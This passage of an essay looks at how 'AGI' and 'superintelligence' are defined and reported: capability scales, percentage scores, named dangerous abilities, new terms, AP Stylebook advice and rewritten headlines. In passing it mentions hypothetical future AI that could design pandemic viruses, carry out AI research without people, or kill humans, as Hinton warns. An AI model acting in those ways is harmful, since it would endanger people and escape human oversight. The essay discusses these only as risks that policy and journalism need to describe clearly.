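Morris and colleagues' scale is less good at placing a real system. They say that exact placement would need a standard set of tasks, which they don't provide. GPT-6 Astra beats experts at some tasks and falls short of a competent employee at others, so whether it has reached Level 2 on "most" tasks depends on which tasks are counted. The scale also has only two values for breadth. A system excellent at law and medicine but useless at everything else would fit neither "narrow" nor "general" comfortably. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this criticism, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They propose five grades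 of generality instead.

Google DeepMind's own researchers have since moved away from the levels. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for roughly Level 2 and consider finer distinctions unnecessary for their purpose. Their standard for superintelligence is much higher than Level 5. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. Yet they also say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, which was Level 3 or "Expert AGI" in 2023, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

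*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, replaces the single level with a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education and work out what share of them it beats. The profile would show where a system is strong and where it is weak, which a single level hides. The paper's only examples are of hypothetical systems, though, and it reports large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention and social cognition.

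Other researchers have published their own scales, including those in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025). Here are the first three levels of each.

| Level | Google DeepMind, general systems | *How Far Are We From AGI* | *Kardashev-Style Scale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging AGI | Embryonic AGI | Agentic language model |
| 2 | Competent AGI | Superhuman AGI | Self-improving AI |
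| 3 | Expert AGI | Ultimate AGI | "Baby AGI" |

Someone who says only that an AI system has reached Level 2 could mean that it matches a typical skilled worker, is superhuman, or improves itself, depending on the scale. Numbered levels work for cars largely because people use one scale, from the engineering body SAE International, and AI has no equivalent.

### Scores

The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues lets a speaker say how close a system is to AGI as a percentage. A grader gives the system tests adapted from ones psychologists use on people. For example, the system has to say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and to recall the gist of a story. Instead of saying "GPT-5 is close to AGI", the speaker can say "GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories", and anyone who doubts that can repeat the tests.

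Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists had settled on the ten abilities before anyone applied them to AGI, so a company can't define AGI as whatever its model is good at. The weights given to the abilities are newer and more arbitrary. If memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%.

Many readers will also take 57% to mean that AI is a little over halfway to AGI, but the method doesn't show that the remaining points will take as much work as the earlier ones did. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities because a total can hide a complete failure in one of them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores for the same reason.

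Such a weakness can also be hard to notice in use. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses one ability to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model with no long-term memory can keep a huge amount of text in its working memory. That may be enough for an afternoon's work but not for a project lasting weeks, so a customer who tried the model for an afternoon would think the problem had been solved.

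Because people do the grading, two graders can also reach different totals. A news report that gives a score should therefore name the grader.

### Named abilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rather drop the term "AGI". They argue that AI's abilities are too uneven for any single point to mark the arrival of AGI, since AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. They want policy to depend instead on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research.

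Instead of "We need rules before AGI arrives", a minister could say "We need rules before anyone releases a model with an expert's knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous". Scientists could test for that ability without waiting for agreement on a definition of general intelligence, which may never come. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects published definitions of AGI, including one that requires it to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which most people would call superintelligence.

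For laws and safety rules, this is the best of the proposals, because it names what people are worried about. Thresholds based on training computation are easier to check but only loosely related to the danger. This proposal is still somewhat vague. OpenAI's agents are clearly not fully autonomous, since in October they still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting a few hours, but someone would have to decide whether a 90% success rate was enough. The list also covers only dangers that its authors thought of and considered grave. A model with none of the three abilities could still, for example, put millions of people out of work.

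Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang keep the word "superintelligence", which they consider much less vague than "AGI". This view was defensible in 2025, when the word nearly always meant something vastly more capable than people, but it is weaker now that the US government uses the word for spam filters.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Schmidt helped to write the scored definition of AGI. That paper also gives separate names to several dangerous kinds of AI and says that some could arrive before AGI, so it may be less of a change of mind than it looks. "Pandemic AI" could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without people. These names are less precise than a full description, but they fit in a headline, and what they describe is hard to mistake for a chatbot.

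### New names

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI) and measuring it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. "We are building AGI" would then become "We are building SAI", which most listeners wouldn't understand. Even someone who had read the paper couldn't fully test the claim, because an SAI must be able to learn tasks beyond human ability that have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues don't define that word, although they insist that any good definition must allow people to measure progress.

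The paper also shows that specialists can lose track of these definitions. It lists the one from OpenAI's Charter twice in its table of flawed definitions, once under the wrong authors, and gives a different reason for rejecting it each time.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "AGI" to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treats systems with a lot of all three as the most dangerous. This makes an excellent checklist, but it fails as a name because a reader who sees "AGI" in print can't tell that the letters have a new meaning.

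New names often don't last, even with the people who invent them. Morris and colleagues describe Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 proposal of "Artificial Capable Intelligence" and its test, which gives an AI $100,000 to see whether it can make $1 million within several months. By November 2025, Suleyman was promoting "humanist superintelligence". Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" hasn't displaced "AGI" either. Readers also have to distinguish AGI from ASI (artificial superintelligence), SAI and the government's SI.

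### Rules for reporters

In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP) added advice on covering AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* summarises the advice. The AP advises reporters to beware of far-fetched claims by developers, to check what company representatives say about the power of their technology before quoting them, and not to focus entirely on the distant future at the expense of present concerns.

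The AP Stylebook's guide *AI* says that artificial intelligence and artificial general intelligence "are not synonymous". It tells writers to use "chatbot" as the general word and not to call every chatbot ChatGPT. It also tells them not to shorten "artificial general intelligence" to "AGI" after the first mention, except in quotations, where they should explain the abbreviation. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May 2026 edition added "AI agent" and asks writers to explain what the agent is for.

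The entry on AGI describes it as a branch of AI that aims at systems as good as humans "or even better" at a wide variety of tasks, so a reporter who followed the entry could still call a superintelligence AGI.

In September 2026 AP reminded writers that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies* (Landymore, 2026) collects angry replies from people at AI companies. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that any definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes a system that can solve famous mathematical problems by itself. The rule is sensible advice against writing that a chatbot wants to be free. But it makes a claim about everything called AI, on a question that philosophers still dispute, and it could lead readers to assume that a superintelligence would be harmless.

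In 2022, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 pitfalls in AI journalism that overlaps with AP's advice. They warn reporters against repeating companies' publicity terms, treating company spokespeople as neutral and making unjustified claims about future progress. The list came out shortly before ChatGPT, so it is mainly about exaggerated accounts of existing tools.

Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of Tom's Guide, gives the simplest rule in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. If an executive says a company is working towards superintelligence, her headline has to make clear that it is still a goal. "Meta's superintelligence" would become "the superintelligence that Meta hopes to build". The rule adds only a few words and needs no definition. It doesn't help when an executive says that AGI is already here, but Caswell's other questions do: what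 the test measured, who carried it out, and whether the system does as well outside its maker's demonstrations.

### Three sentences rewritten

A clear sentence about AI should state which system it is about, whether that system exists, who is making the claim, and any measurement behind it. Here are three real statements rewritten to do that. The first is Greg Brockman's, the second is from a headline about Geoffrey Hinton, and the third is from Trump's order, as quoted in *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026).

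| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era." | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally thinks that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, may be AGI, a term with no agreed definition. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of office work. |
| "AI could kill humans" | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, warns that a future system cleverer than people could kill them. Nobody has built such a system, so his warning rests on judgement. |
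| AI's improving capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence" | President Trump says AI has improved so much that it needs a new name. The government will now call all AI "Super Intelligence", including simple programs such as spam filters. |

Ordinary words were enough for the rewritten versions, without any levels, total scores or new names, but the writer had to know more than the original sentence said. To rewrite the third, the writer had to look up the order's definition of Super Intelligence. The sentence from the order contains no measurement, so the new version can't include one either.

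The rewriting also requires choosing a measurement. Brockman's supporters might have cited Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while his critics might have cited its failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naming the measurement at least lets readers see that choice.

All three versions are too long for a headline, but adding the single word "future" gives most of the improvement, as in "AI pioneer warns future AI could kill humans".

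Reporters can't rewrite some statements without asking the speaker what they meant. For example, when Mark Zuckerberg said that Muse is how Meta brings "personal superintelligence to everyone", he could have meant a plan or a product. A reporter who can't find out which he meant should say that it is unclear.

### Will clearer wording spread?

Precise terms tend to spread slowly. Google DeepMind's levels were almost three years old when Brockman and Jensen Huang announced AGI, and neither mentioned a level. "Super Intelligence" spread much faster. Simkins reports that within about a month of Trump's order, the US Navy told all personnel to use the term immediately and gave commanders 30 days to check their public material. According to Tom's Guide, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk used the term on their next earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

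The government's term spread quickly, despite being vague, because a president ordered people to use it. Clearer wording will probably catch on first where someone can require it, such as a newsroom with a strict editor or a regulator that rejects vague filings. Ted Lieu's promise about how the new Congress will use "SI" is an attempt to do this in Congress.

Another objection is that every new term adds to the confusion. This has already happened with scales, where "Level 2" has three meanings, and SAI is unlikely to do better. The objection applies much less to named abilities, and hardly at all to Caswell's rule, which introduces no new term.

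The objection to precise wording that deserves most sympathy is that people may need a vivid word to grasp a large risk. "Superintelligence" immediately suggests something enormous. "A system that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks" is more exact, but it would alarm few people. If warnings about superintelligence are right, a careful phrase that nobody remembers could do more harm than a loose one that makes people pay attention.

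A warning can be both vivid and precise. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence uses the vivid word "superintelligence" and then defines it. Vivid words also lose their force when overused, so the more often companies and governments call ordinary products superintelligence, the less the word will frighten people when a warning is needed.

None of these proposals came with an experiment testing whether it improves readers' understanding. Experiments on other wording by Langer, Hou and their colleagues weakly suggest that careful labels matter most in headlines and poll questions, where people have little other information.

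News coverage doesn't settle the question either. AP had been giving its advice for three years when Astra came out, but only four of the ten launch reports compared earlier clearly separated the claim from the product throughout, including in the headline. Nobody knows how many would have done so without the advice.

Researchers could show some people the original sentences and others the rewritten ones, then ask which system each sentence was about and whether that system exists. People who read the rewritten versions would almost certainly score higher immediately afterward, because those versions contain the answers. It would be more useful to ask again a week later, and to test whether those readers had become better at interpreting new vague headlines.
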